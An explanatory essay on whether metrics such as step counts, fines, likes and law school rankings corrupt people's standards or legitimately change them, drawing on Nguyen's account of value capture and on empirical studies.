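# When a metric changes what people value: corruption or legitimate evolution?

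## What does it mean for a metric to change a standard?

A metric is a number, score or ranking that people use to report how well something is doing. School grades, hospital waiting times, citation counts and the daily total on a fitness tracker are all metrics. People usually introduce a metric to serve a standard, which is the set of criteria a person or group uses to judge whether something is good or well done. For instance, teachers have ideas about what makes a good essay, and they use grades to report how well an essay meets them. After some years, people who live or work under a metric may come to judge by the score itself, and their original criteria may weaken or disappear. Philosophers disagree about how to describe this change and whether it is bad.

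### A walker and her step counter

A woman who walks for her health buys a step counter. To her, health loosely means climbing the stairs without losing her breath, sleeping well, keeping her knees in working order and feeling at ease in her body. These are her old standard, the criteria she used before the metric took hold, and whatever criteria she uses afterwards are her new standard. The step count is easier to check on a busy day than the old criteria, and she has some reason to think that she does her health more good on days when she walks more, so she lets the count stand in for health. A metric or rule that stands in for something harder to assess directly is a proxy. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, cites test scores as a proxy for education and GDP as a proxy for welfare, and grants that proxies are useful because the things people care about are often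 too complicated to measure.

She may use the count as information. She might check it on Sundays, notice that she hardly moves on office days, and start taking the stairs. She knows more than she did but means the same thing by health. She can also rely more heavily on the count without changing her standard. She might set a target of eight thousand steps a day and, on an ordinary evening, go out to finish them without asking whether that walk will do her any good. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) calls this controlled use of a proxy, provided that she occasionally checks the target against her fuller idea of health. If she feels better and moves more easily after three months, she keeps the target. If not, she changes it or stops using the counter.

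Or she may game the step count. Gaming means raising the score without serving the goal behind it, while one's own standard stays the same. Her employer offers cheaper health insurance to staff who average ten thousand steps, so she shakes her wrist in front of the television. She knows the shaking isn't exercise, and her idea of health is the same even though her behaviour has changed a good deal. A record of what people do under a metric therefore cannot show, without further evidence, whether their standard has changed.

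In another version of the story she never cheats, and she still says she walks for her health. But each evening she judges the day by the count. She gives up her weekly swim because it adds nothing to the total, and she walks on a sore knee to reach ten thousand. Nguyen calls this application capture, in which people still sincerely profess the old value but decide particular cases by the metric. He gives the example of an academic who would always describe his core values as truth, wisdom and understanding, but who judges each of his articles by its citations and the rank of the journal. The walker would answer a questionnaire about her values just as she would have on the day she bought the counter.

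On most evenings, application capture and controlled use look the same, because in both cases someone counting her steps is out finishing them. They differ in whether she ever reviews the count in light of her fuller values, and whether she would drop it if it failed them. People can move from one to the other without deciding to. Nguyen reports that many people have told him they put on a Fitbit for health or happiness and found years later that they had forgotten that larger aim. This is informal testimony from people who noticed the change. *The tyranny of targets*, a Financial Times column published under that title by FT Chinese, describes how a running watch helped its writer discover the joy of running but also led him to run through injury.

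Finally, she may come to care about the steps themselves. When asked why she walks, she now talks about keeping up her average. If a doctor told her that half the steps and a weekly swim would be better for her, she would count the missing steps as a loss. Nguyen calls this wholesale capture, which is distinguished by a change in both how she acts and how she describes her values.

Application capture and wholesale capture are both forms of what Nguyen calls value capture, which he defines by three conditions. First, an agent has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Second, the agent is in a setting, often an institution, that offers an explicit expression of some value, usually a simplified or quantified one. Third, that expression, unmodified, comes to dominate the agent's practical reasoning in the area concerned. The agent may be a group, such as a university department. The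 definition applies whether or not the agent consents, so a woman who buys the counter hoping it will take over her decisions is captured if it does.

The words "in unmodified form" exclude some changes of standard from Nguyen's account of value capture. Suppose the counter gets her out of the house, she discovers that she likes long walks by the river, and she comes to think of time outdoors as part of being well. A metric set off this change, but she worked out the new standard for herself, so Nguyen would not call it capture. A verdict on value capture therefore does not automatically apply to every change of standard that a metric sets off.

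### Rescher's patterns of value change

"Her values changed" can mean several things. In 1967 the American philosopher Nicholas Rescher published a classification of the ways in which the values of a society change, with particular attention to technology. Nickel (2025), in *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change*, revives it after decades in which, he says, it had little direct effect on ethics. The patterns he reports are these, with examples from the walker's life:

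- Acquisition and abandonment: people take up a value or give one up. She begins to prize an unbroken run of successful days, which once meant nothing to her, and she no longer sees any good in an idle afternoon.
- Redistribution: a value spreads to more people in a society, or fewer people hold it. Fitness used to interest two runners in her office, and after the firm hands out counters it interests everybody.
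- Rescaling: a value gains or loses weight in relation to others. Exercise used to give way to dinner with friends, and now dinner gives way to exercise.
- Redeployment: people extend a value to things they had not applied it to. She starts to worry about whether the dog is fit.
- Restandardization: people change the scale on which they assess how far they have achieved a value. Being fit used to mean reaching the fourth floor without panting, and now it means ten thousand steps.

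Rescher later lengthened the list. *Values and the Future*, a review in *Reason* magazine of the 1969 volume he edited with Kurt Baier, also mentions emphasis, de-emphasis and the retargeting of a value's implementation. *Understanding value change* (van de Poel, 2022) gives a shorter list for a society's values: a new value can arise, or an existing one can change in meaning, relative importance or the number of people who hold it. The two lists overlap heavily, and restandardization is closest to a change of meaning.

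Metrics work mainly through restandardization and rescaling. Restandardization is the direct effect. A metric is a scale for assessing achievement, so adopting one as the measure of health changes the scale. Application capture is restandardization in one person's daily decisions. She still uses the word "health" and gives it the same priority as before, but she now uses a different test to judge whether she has achieved it.

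Rescaling comes about less directly, because some goods are easier to count than others. Nguyen tells of a couple who wore Fitbits on a long European holiday. They would not go to the opera because it yielded too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not met the day's goal. He guesses that they never decided that steps were more important than art or friendship. The step count was clear, the competing considerations were vague, and no one sells a comparable device for friendship. The couple's criteria for a good dinner with friends may not have changed, and friendship may have lost ground only because steps were counted and it was not. The story is second-hand and Nguyen is guessing at what the couple thought, but it shows how a metric for one value can reduce the weight of another that nobody has measured.

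The remaining patterns tend to follow from these. An employer who scores everybody's steps will probably spread the concern for fitness, which is redistribution. Wholesale capture is harder to place because a single case can pass through more than one of Rescher's patterns. It usually begins as restandardization, when the walker measures her health in steps for so long that she loses sight of what she was measuring. It ends with her acquiring one value, steps, and abandoning another, health.

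Unlike the walker, some people have no earlier standard for a metric to change. Her daughter, for example, might get a step counter at ten and form her first ideas about fitness while wearing it. Nguyen counts such cases as capture too, because the child takes on a ready-made value instead of working out her own. Nickel describes a related pattern, emergent value change, in which people, often young ones, adopt values that belong to a new activity or technology without giving up any they already held. It makes little sense to say that the daughter's standard has changed. The change is in the family or the society, where one generation judges fitness by different criteria from the last.

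### How this differs from Goodhart's law

The best-known trouble with metrics is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Its popular form holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Neth explains the mechanism with a small model taken from earlier work by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. Suppose that only two things matter, *x* and *y* (Neth calls them happiness and beauty), and that the value of a situation is their sum. Resources are limited, so 2<sup>*x*</sup> + 2<sup>*y*</sup> can be at most 20, and neither quantity can fall below zero. Someone starts with 3 of each, for a total of 6. If she can measure only *x* and pushes it as high as she can, she puts all her resources into *x* and ends with about 4.25 of it and no *y*, for a total of about 4.25. If *x* is whatever the step counter registers and *y* is the rest of health, the walker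 has more steps but is worse off.

In that model the goal stays fixed at *x* + *y*, which is why we can say things got worse. When a metric changes the standard, the goal itself changes. Suppose the walker stops caring about *y*. By her old standard the same history is still a fall from 6 to 4.25, but by her new standard, *x* alone, it is a rise from 3 to 4.25. The gap between measure and goal, which is the problem in Goodhart's law, has closed because she gave up her old goal, without any improvement in the measure. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Value capture*, illustrates this with the forum's "karma" score. A writer who chases karma as a flawed proxy for good posts can do badly by her own standards, but once she values karma for its own sake it is less obvious what has gone wrong. Close agreement between a score and what people want is therefore weak evidence that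 the score is a good one, because either may have changed to match the other.

### Describing the change and judging it

Everything so far describes changes of standard and leaves open whether they are good or bad. Van de Poel distinguishes descriptive accounts of why a value change occurred from normative accounts of whether it was desirable. Nickel offers his model only as a description. As working definitions, a corruption is a change of standard that there is good reason to reject because of how it came about or what it displaced, and a legitimate evolution is a change for which there is no such reason.

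On one view, the walker's new standard is a corruption because she has replaced an idea of health that fitted her own life with a number that suits the people who make and sell wristbands. Her satisfaction with the change does not make up for the loss, because she now uses that number to judge how well she is doing.

On the opposing view, nobody has ever had a standard of health that was independent of instruments. A woman who judged her health by the bathroom scales was no closer to one than a woman who judges it by her step count. Human norms have changed along with writing, clocks and money, and the walker's change is another of the same kind. It may turn out well or badly, but it isn't corruption merely because a metric triggered it.

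Philosophers have proposed four tests for deciding whether a change of standard is corruption or legitimate evolution: whether people changed their standard autonomously, whether they would endorse the new one on reflection, whether it came about through a fair process, and whether rival standards survive alongside it.

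## What is the evidence that metrics change standards and not only behaviour?

Most metrics come with rewards attached, and a reward can change what people do while their standard stays the same, as it did when the walker shook her wrist for cheaper insurance. Evidence of a changed standard therefore has to be something that rewards alone would not produce. Three signs come close to that:

- Persistence: people keep up the new conduct after the metric, or the reward attached to it, has gone. The walker's counter breaks, and she still won't go swimming because swimming isn't steps.
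- No stakes: people steer by the metric where they gain nothing by it. In 99% Invisible's *The Score*, a podcast episode about his work, Nguyen admits to thinking that he should cut his child's screen time, although he considers minutes a very poor measure of what anyone does with a screen. No one rewards him for a lower total.
- Changed reasons: people describe or justify their aims differently, as the walker does once she talks about her average.

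All three kinds of evidence can mislead. People may keep following a metric after it is removed out of habit, or because of something they learned while it was in force. Where there is no formal reward, they may follow it for prestige. They also pick up whatever vocabulary their institution favours. Application capture causes the opposite error, in which researchers miss a real change in standards because the reasons people give stay the same.

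### Late parents in Haifa

The best-known evidence on persistence concerns a fine that researchers later removed. A fine is a price, not a metric, because it doesn't measure how well anything is going, but like a metric it puts a number on conduct that people had judged without one.

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for twenty weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents came late. The contract mentioned no penalty for lateness. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. At the start of the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of ten shekels per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. That was about $2.70, at a time when a baby-sitter earned fifteen to twenty shekels an hour. The other four centres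 had no fine. At the start of the seventeenth week, the six centres cancelled the fine without explanation.

The table averages Gneezy and Rustichini's figures for the individual centres.

| Late pick-ups per centre per week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, fine in force | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, fine withdrawn | 18.7 | 8.3 |

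Late pick-ups doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. All six centres that imposed the fine had more late pick-ups in the last four weeks than in the first four, while none of the four centres without a fine did.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations, and only the first involves a change of standard. In that explanation, parents used to see the teacher who stayed late as a kind person whose patience they should not abuse. The fine led them to see her extra time as a service, and people may buy as much of a service as they find convenient. To explain the last four weeks as well, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add another norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity." They concede that using three norms to explain three facts is not ideal.

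The other explanation is that parents learned what kind of owner they were dealing with. Before the fine, they did not know what would happen to a family that was late too often, and the centre might have expelled the child. Gneezy and Rustichini model this as a game in which strict owners are willing to expel a child and mild owners can only charge a fine. Parents cannot tell which kind of owner they have, so they limit their lateness to avoid provoking her. When she introduces a small fine, they conclude that she is mild. Lateness goes up because the extra time is worth more to them than ten shekels, and it stays up after the fine ends because they still know that she is mild. In this explanation, parents' idea of good conduct has not changed. The gradual rise in lateness over the first few weeks fits it well, since parents would have been testing how far they could go.

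Gneezy and Rustichini say that they cannot refute either explanation with their data. They also mention a third possibility, that once several parents are late the teacher has to stay anyway, so one more late parent adds almost nothing to her burden. The fine may have shifted the centres from a pattern of few late parents to one of many. The data are counts of arrivals, so they don't show how parents thought about being late.

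Later work has not reproduced the rise in lateness. *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, turned the Haifa set-up into written scenarios for people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. In its initial results, fines reduced the lateness that participants expected, and it found no shift in their moral judgements of lateness. What people expect to do is weaker evidence than what parents in Haifa did, but the explanation from norms is a claim about how people see lateness, and a survey is a reasonable way to test that.

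The other case is Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that the town began to fine late parents at its thirty-two municipal leisure centres in January 2013, and that late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013. The town had consulted parents beforehand, and its messages to them stressed the trouble that lateness caused the staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and as a last resort the town could exclude a child. Deschamps and Pénin think these features explain the difference from Haifa. Both of the main explanations are consistent with this. Parents who know that exclusion is possible have not learned that a fine is the worst that can happen, and parents who have heard how lateness affects the staff are less likely to think they are buying a service. Lateness was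 also much rarer in Asnières before the fine, at 0.6% of pick-ups, against roughly one in twenty in the six Haifa centres. Because the town kept its fine, the case does not show whether the effects of a fine persist after it is removed.

### Counting without rewards

Jordan Etkin, a marketing researcher at Duke University, tested how a count affects people when no prize depends on it. *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification* (Etkin, 2016) reports six experiments in which people coloured shapes, walked or read, and only some could see how much they had done. Etkin paid participants for taking part and, in the basic set-up, gave them no target.

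In the colouring experiment, 105 students coloured simple figures for ten minutes. Those who saw a running total finished 8.7 shapes on average, against 6.9 for the rest. They also used fewer colours, and independent coders rated their drawings as less creative. In another experiment, 95 students spent a day with a pedometer. One group could choose whether to wear one that showed their steps, and all but four did. The comparison group wore one with the lid taped shut. Those who could see the count walked more but rated walking as less enjoyable, at 4.8 against 5.3 on a seven-point scale. Enjoyment and step count were uncorrelated, so walking more did not explain the lower rating.

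In these studies, people did more of whatever Etkin counted, although nothing was at stake for them. The drawing study comes closest to showing a change in what counts as doing well, because the students gave up some colour and invention for a higher number. But participants may have taken the counter on the screen as a hint about what the experimenter wanted. Etkin argues that nerves about being watched cannot explain why people enjoyed reading less, because the loss of enjoyment disappeared when the instructions described reading as useful work, even though participants still knew they were being tracked. That argument does not cover the extra pages, which people read however the task was described, so a hint from the experimenter could still explain them.

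Two of the experiments tested what happens after a metric is removed, and their results are not what value capture would lead us to expect. Etkin had 236 online participants read for eight minutes, half of them with a page count on the screen, and then had everyone read for two more minutes without one. In those two minutes, the first group read less than the others, 3.75 pages against 4.20, though they should have kept up the pace if they had come to judge their reading by pages. In the last experiment, with 66 students, nine of the 33 who had been able to check a page count wanted to go on reading, against sixteen of the 33 who had not. The count stopped motivating people once it was removed, and some loss of interest remained. Etkin's explanation is that counting makes a pleasure feel like work, and in a further experiment with 100 students, those with a visible step count did rate walking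 as closer to work than those without one. That is a change in how people regard an activity, and so a modest instance of changed reasons, but it differs from adopting the count as a standard. The two-minute result is also ambiguous, because fewer pages in a fixed time could mean closer reading.

Flora and Brown (2021), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, object that Etkin's tasks lasted only ten minutes or a single day and that participants who need payment may not find a task very interesting in the first place. They instead surveyed 34 committed cyclists. Nearly all used a bike computer, which shows figures such as speed and distance, and on average they said it made cycling more enjoyable and more interesting. The survey would have missed anyone whom the numbers had put off cycling, because Flora and Brown handed out their questionnaires at a training camp and a triathlon club dinner. However,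 Etkin's own data partly support their finding. In an additional test with 300 people, the page count seemed to raise enjoyment among readers whose goal was to read as many pages as possible, though the result was only marginally significant. A metric that serves a goal people already have may not affect their enjoyment, or may even increase it.

*Living by the numbers* also reports a positive effect. In two online experiments with 331 people, on fitness and carbon footprints, self-tracking raised the motivation participants expected to feel. Such expectations are a poor guide here, because most of the people Etkin offered a step count wanted one, and as a group they wrongly predicted that it would make walking more enjoyable.

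Selection is also a problem for any survey of people who already track themselves. Pan, Reiff and Etkin (2024), in *Consumer Demand for Personal Quantification*, combined surveys, experiments and web data, with a total sample of 8,101, and found that people prefer to track what they already consider important. If people who own step counters care more about steps than people who don't, they may have cared more before they bought the counter.

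### Likes and national rankings

The number of likes on a post is a metric that other people control. If likes can change people's standards, they could plausibly change the standard for what deserves moral outrage. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021) reports two observational studies of 7,331 Twitter users and 12.7 million tweets, and two experiments with 240 participants. People who received positive feedback for expressing outrage became more likely to express it later.

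No money was involved, but the likes themselves are a reward. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* found across four large datasets that people's posting fitted the models psychologists use for animals learning from rewards, and an experiment that varied the rate of reward supported this. Likes also carry information. The British Psychological Society's digest of the outrage research describes a second route, norm learning, in which people express more outrage because their friends and followers do. It also reports that likes and shares had more influence on people in politically moderate networks. Someone in such a network who learns from her likes that outrage is welcome may express more of it without changing her view of what is outrageous.

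Outraged posts are also an unreliable guide to how outraged their writers are. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how much outrage they felt when they posted, and observers who read the messages inferred more outrage than the writers reported. *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging* offers some evidence about the feeling itself. It found that a person's self-reported anger, disgust and repulsion were about a fifth of a standard deviation higher with Twitter use. This is a correlation, and a person may simply use Twitter more when angry. To show that likes had changed a standard, researchers would need to find people condemning more things, or condemning them more harshly, in places without likes.

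The United Nations' Human Development Index looks like a better case of a metric with no stakes. It combines life expectancy, schooling and income into one score and ranks countries by it. According to Nguyen's account of research by the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, the committee behind the index published the ranking with a long report on how complicated quality of life is, and stated that the ranking was a gross simplification. Most readers ignored the report, and governments around the world became very keen to move up the ranking, although no concrete reward depended on it. Nguyen concludes that the index captured whole cultures of government.

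A rank can be politically useful to a government even without any formal reward. The government can boast to voters about a good rank, and a minister can use a poor one to argue for a bigger budget. A government that presses for a higher place may therefore value the rank for itself, or may only find it useful. Stronger evidence that its standards had changed would be a ministry choosing the policy that raised the score over one its own officials thought better for the population. Merry's observation, as Nguyen reports it, doesn't go that far, but it does show that a published warning about a metric's limits may do little to restrain how people use it.

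### Law schools and their applicants

The fullest evidence that a metric can change people's reasons comes from American law schools, which *U.S. News & World Report* ranks every year. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied the effects in *Engines of Anxiety*, and Nguyen relies heavily on their book in his account of value capture. According to his summary, applicants used to learn about a school by reading about its mission, talking to people or visiting. Some schools concentrated on academic research, some on corporate law and others on serving poorer communities nearby, and choosing between them led many applicants to ask what they wanted from a legal career. The ranking depends mostly on the grades and admission-test scores of incoming students and on how many graduates find jobs.

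Incentives explain nearly everything about how administrators respond to rankings. Espeland and Sauder (2009), in *Rating the Rankings*, report that most educators criticise the rankings' methods and resent their influence, but cannot ignore how a change in rank affects applications and the school's standing with alumni. Reactions inside schools ranged from champagne and bonuses to emergency meetings and fear for jobs. A dean who resents the ranking while trying to climb it has probably kept at least part of her old standard.

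The schools themselves are a harder case. According to Nguyen's summary, most of them have abandoned their distinct missions and reorganised admissions and teaching around the ranking, because a school that kept to its mission fell in the ranking and then lost donations and applicants. That pressure is again enough to explain their conduct. But a school's standards consist partly of whom it admits, whom it hires and what it teaches. After enough years of hiring and admitting with the ranking in mind, a school may have nobody left who would return to the old mission if the ranking disappeared, even if every dean regretted the change.

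The strongest claim concerns the applicants. Espeland and Sauder read online discussions among prospective students and found that most seemed to care about the ranking directly. They took it for granted that they should aim for the best school they could get into, and by "best" they meant the highest-ranked. Nguyen treats this as a clear case of value capture, while accepting that some students were responding to employers, who also look at rank. A student who wants a good job therefore has a reason to talk exactly as these students did. A ranking also gives applicants information that was once hard to get. And people who discuss admissions online may be more preoccupied with rank than those who don't.

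These objections weaken the case but don't defeat it. An applicant who uses rank only as a route to a job should be willing to trade it against other things. Nguyen gives the example of a would-be immigration lawyer who wants a school with enough prestige to give her influence, but also one that will teach her the work, so she doesn't simply pick the highest-ranked. Students who never ask what kind of law they want to practise don't obviously make that kind of trade. Espeland and Sauder's *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) claims in its subtitle that public measures "recreate social worlds", and the applicants are the best evidence for a claim that strong.

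### How strong is the case for lasting change?

There is fairly good evidence that a count can change what people do when nobody rewards them for it. There is only weak evidence that a metric lastingly changes a standard someone already held. Gneezy and Rustichini observed parents for only four weeks after the fine ended, and Etkin observed readers for two minutes.

Some accounts cover longer periods, but they rely on memory. Nguyen's account of his own career is among the most detailed. As a young philosopher he came to assume that success meant publishing in highly ranked journals. Nobody told him to care about the rankings, but his colleagues talked in those terms. After ten years his work bored him so much that he nearly left the profession. He then stopped following the rankings and wrote about what made him curious. The change in his standards lasted for years and then reversed. His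 boredom suggests that he had never fully lost his old standard. Ignoring the rankings had also seemed likely to ruin his career, so it is hard to tell how far he followed them because he believed in them and how far because it was prudent.

The weakness of this evidence gives little reason to think that standards stay the same. Experiments lasting minutes are badly suited to detecting a process that people describe as taking years, and a questionnaire about values will miss application capture entirely. A better test would be to have people judge particular cases. For example, researchers could give law graduates descriptions of several schools with the ranks removed, ask which they would recommend to a younger friend and why, and ask again years later, when the rank of their own school no longer affects their careers.

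The better-supported kind of lasting change happens when newcomers learn the metric as their standard, without anyone having to change their mind. An applicant who first encounters law schools as a ranked list has no older criteria to lose. If each new group of applicants learns to choose that way, the profession's standard changes as older lawyers retire. Espeland and Sauder's findings fit this replacement better than they fit the conversion of individual applicants. Laboratory studies that last a single afternoon could not detect it.

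## Why do critics call such a change corruption?

People whose values a metric has changed may not complain, so critics cannot rely on complaints as evidence of harm. An applicant who has only ever known law schools as a ranked list does not miss other ways of judging them, and the walker likes her step counter. Critics also cannot simply object that the metric was forced on people, since many buy a counter hoping it will change what motivates them. Nguyen accepts all this but argues that people lose something through value capture, even if they choose it knowing exactly how it works.

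He considers three possible harms. People may lose something good in itself when they stop shaping their values in detail. Nguyen leaves that idea undeveloped, because he could not square it with how much of anyone's values comes from other people. Fully explicit values may also be too crude to hold everything that people care about, a possibility he explores in other work. The harm he sets out to establish concerns standardization. Large institutions formulate metrics for their own purposes, and values made that way are unlikely to suit particular people and small groups. His argument runs roughly as follows:

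1. People live better under values that they have adjusted in the light of their own experience.
2. They can adjust a value in this way only if they have control over its details.
3. Institutions need metrics whose details stay the same for everyone, so the people who live under a metric cannot adjust it.
4. Someone who takes on a metric unmodified as her own value is therefore likely to end up with a value that fits her worse, whether or not she consented.

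Consent makes no difference because the argument is about the content of the value. Nguyen compares the captured person to someone who accepts the licence agreement on a new phone. She is responsible for agreeing, but she could only accept or reject the terms as a whole. Similarly, the walker cannot make her step counter count a swim.

### Fitting values to a life

For the first step, Nguyen draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram's *Practical Induction* (1997). In Millgram's account, people arrive at the specific goals they live by, such as running a faster marathon, by trying a goal for a while and noticing how life goes under it, rather than by deducing it from a general idea of the good life. If they are absorbed and interested, they have some evidence that the goal suits them, and if they are bored and listless, they have evidence that it doesn't. They then keep the goal, adjust it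 or give it up. Millgram calls this practical induction because people learn what to pursue from experience, much as they learn other things.

Nguyen's example is his own rock climbing. Like most beginners, he tried to work his way up the accepted scale of difficulty for climbs. Some climbers flourish with that goal, but it made him feel inadequate and filled his climbing days with exhaustion and dread. He then looked for the most elegant climbs and tried to do them as delicately as he could, and he came home restored and happy. Both goals were ways of valuing climbing, and he had to try them to learn which suited him.

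Groups can adjust their values too. Improvising comedians have learned to accept every suggestion from a partner and build on it, a rule that would work badly in a philosophy seminar. Nguyen also cites the urban writer Jane Jacobs, who observed that people in dense cities prize privacy, so they avoid needless eye contact and keep out of other people's conversations. In a thinly populated place, it makes more sense to value friendliness towards strangers.

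People and small groups can make these adjustments well because they know their own circumstances best. Nguyen compares this with the political theorist Hélène Landemore's argument for democracy, that laws fit a population better when its members contribute what they know. A distant institution lacks that knowledge, and Nguyen cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that central decision makers can serve only the average person.

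### Why a better metric would not solve the problem

Nguyen argues that a better metric would not solve the walker's problem, because the same features that make a metric useful to an institution make it a bad personal value. His main source is *Trust in Numbers* (1995), Theodore Porter's history of quantification.

Porter's example is land, which people in England once measured in hides. A hide was as much land as an average family needed to live on, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than in poor country. An acre is the same size everywhere. A king who gives each of his soldiers a hide gives them all roughly the same living, while ten acres each may make one comfortable and leave another hungry. In that respect the hide is the better measure. But only local people, who know the soil and the weather, can say how much land makes up a hide. An official in a distant capital can neither work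 it out nor check it, so governments that centralized moved to measures like the acre.

Porter argues that qualitative judgements carry a good deal of detail but make sense only to people with the right background. Turning them into numbers removes the detail, and what remains can be shared between strangers and added up. The political scientist James Scott makes a related claim in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), that large organizations can manage only what they have put into a form they can process.

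School grades have a similar history. A teacher's written comments can discuss the clarity of one essay and the originality of another, and can give a future nurse different advice from a future lawyer. A grade can't do that, but an admissions officer can average grades and use them to sort thousands of applicants. According to research by Jack Schneider and Ethan Hutt that Nguyen cites, early American grading schemes varied from school to school and existed mainly to encourage learning. Administrators and employers were the ones who wanted a uniform system they could read at a glance.

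Three features of institutional metrics therefore hinder tailoring. They are narrow, because they include only what people can report in the same way everywhere. They also leave users nothing to interpret. Two people can reasonably disagree about what a good education is, but not about what a law school's rank is. And they are built into software and procedures that users cannot change. None of this requires bad intentions, since a well-meaning charity with many branches also needs uniform information.

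### Why people take metrics on

People who work in institutions often have to report metrics, but they could do so without caring about them. Nguyen gives several reasons why they come to care.

People find numbers easy to take in. Psychologists call the ease with which someone processes information cognitive fluency, and they have found that people are more likely to believe a claim when it is familiar or printed in a more legible font. Nguyen suggests that people are likewise more likely to adopt a goal when it is expressed as a number. This is an extrapolation, since the research he cites is about believing statements, not adopting goals.

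Metrics also make it easier to explain yourself. It is easier to tell a stranger that you walked ten thousand steps than to explain why climbing suits you when running never did. When everyone around you has adopted the same metric, you can use it to justify your choices to them and to understand theirs.

The third attraction is relief from complexity. Ordinary values are vague and conflict with one another, and people often can't tell whether they have lived up to them. Nguyen thinks games offer relief from this because players know what they are trying to do and how well they have done it. Someone who adopts a metric as her value gets the same relief in the rest of her life.

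None of these attractions depends on whether the metric suits the person. A number that is easy to read and explain will appeal to the walker whether or not it serves her health, so its appeal is poor evidence that she has chosen well.

### Value swamping and value federalism

Nguyen also considers whether the problem remains when people write the metric themselves. In an example he says is slightly fictionalized, the humanities departments at his university united to resist budget cuts. After long discussion they chose two targets, a 5 percent increase in humanities posts and, over a longer period, a 20 percent increase in the representation of people of colour among the faculty. Nguyen would also have liked to push for creative work and a wider range of intellectual interests. But the departments needed a few clear demands that they could put to the university's leaders and that a changing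 group of representatives could track for years, and nobody had a measure of creativity that met those needs.

Nguyen calls this value swamping. It differs from value capture in that the people whose reasoning the simplified value comes to dominate helped to set it. They consented and approved of the outcome, and something was still lost. He concludes that scale causes a loss of its own. The more varied the people who have to agree on a goal, the less the goal can depend on anything that only some of them understand.

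Nguyen proposes value federalism, in which people hold their values at different scales. He compares this to federal states, which make some laws nationally and leave others to a region or a town, because uniformity matters more for some laws than for others. Clear shared targets make sense for cutting carbon emissions or raising vaccination rates. He finds it much harder to see what anyone gains from a shared specification of fitness, musical taste or how to run a family. People can work towards a large-scale target as members of a collective without letting it govern the rest of their lives.

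The analogy with federal government is weak in one respect, because federal states have constitutions and courts to settle which level of government decides a matter, and Nguyen describes nothing similar for values. An insurer with millions of customers could argue that fitness is the kind of value to pursue at scale, and value federalism has no procedure for judging that claim.

### What *The Score* adds

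In *Objectivity Laundering*, an excerpt from the 2026 book *The Score*, Nguyen also argues that metrics often hide a value judgement behind careful arithmetic. The judgement may be in one of the starting figures. When the US National Park Service weighed the costs and benefits of its investments in 1948, it needed a price for the pleasure of visiting a park, so it put in 12.5 cents per visitor per day, and the rest was accounting. The judgement may also lie in replacing a complicated quality with a simpler one. When a student objected that weight loss, at least, is objectively measurable, Nguyen agreed, and asked when people had started to think that health meant weight loss.

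He thinks no improved metric could solve the problem for health. He follows the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes in arguing that what counts as health depends partly on a person's interests. An Olympic sprinter may accept pain in old age for a medal in two years. A casual climber may accept some pain now to keep climbing into his sixties, and someone else may want above all to walk without pain for as long as possible. Their doctors would be right to use different standards for a healthy knee. Some injuries are bad for any knee, but within such limits no single scale is correct for all three people. The paper had argued that institutions will not produce metrics that fit individuals. If Barnes is right, nobody could produce such metrics for some values.

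The charge against metrics is also limited in scope. Nguyen says that large-scale data suit qualities, such as the effect of antibiotics, that are stable across contexts, can be counted mechanically and involve no value decision.

His account of wine suggests another way a metric can prevent good fit. Professional tasters usually score wine without food, because a wine that is wonderful with roast chicken may be hard to taste beside a peppery steak. High scores raise sales, so many winemakers have turned to big, fruity wines that score well but add little to a meal. Practical induction depends on trying alternatives, and the scores have helped to remove those alternatives from the shops, so drinkers who grow up with high-scoring wines may never find out what they are missing.

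The excerpt also calls value capture "the new bad faith". Bad faith was Jean-Paul Sartre's term for pretending to oneself that one has no choice, as when a man says that he is a police officer and so has to act as he does. This charge applies to fewer cases than the argument about fit. The applicant who assumes that the best law school is the top-ranked one may well be hiding a choice from herself, but a woman who buys a counter because she hopes it will take over her decisions knows that she chose.

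Henderson's *Metrics create hermeneutical injustice* finds the book's claim that metrics deprive people of the concepts they need to make sense of their own experience underspecified, because it does not say how many metrics do this. People accept "Mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" as true although most mosquitoes don't, and the claim about metrics could likewise be true of only a minority. His *Value capture is monocropping for the soul* also doubts the book's contrast between games, whose scores people pick up and put down at will, and metrics, which follow them everywhere. In a deliberately offensive party game, Henderson once played a card about dead parents in front of a friend whose mother had just died. The rules allowed it, but it hurt his friend. If games can affect people's lives outside the game like this, the difference between a harmless score and one that captures people's values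 is a matter of degree.

### Goods that belong to a practice

Nguyen writes mostly about harms and costs. The term "corruption" better fits an older argument by Alasdair MacIntyre, whose *After Virtue* (1981) distinguishes two kinds of goods people can get from an activity. MacIntyre imagines teaching chess to a bright child who does not want to learn, by offering him sweets for playing and more for winning. While the child plays only for sweets, he has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it. MacIntyre hopes the child will in time come to enjoy what chess itself offers, such as a particular kind of analytical skill and strategic imagination, and cheating would then deprive him of those goods.

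The sweets are an external good, as are money, status and power. People can get external goods in many ways, and what one person has, another cannot have. The pleasures and achievements of chess are internal goods. People can get them only by playing chess or something very like it, only people with experience of the game can judge them, and one player's brilliant idea benefits everyone who plays. MacIntyre calls a cooperative activity with goods and standards of this kind a practice, and his examples include the sciences, medicine and farming.

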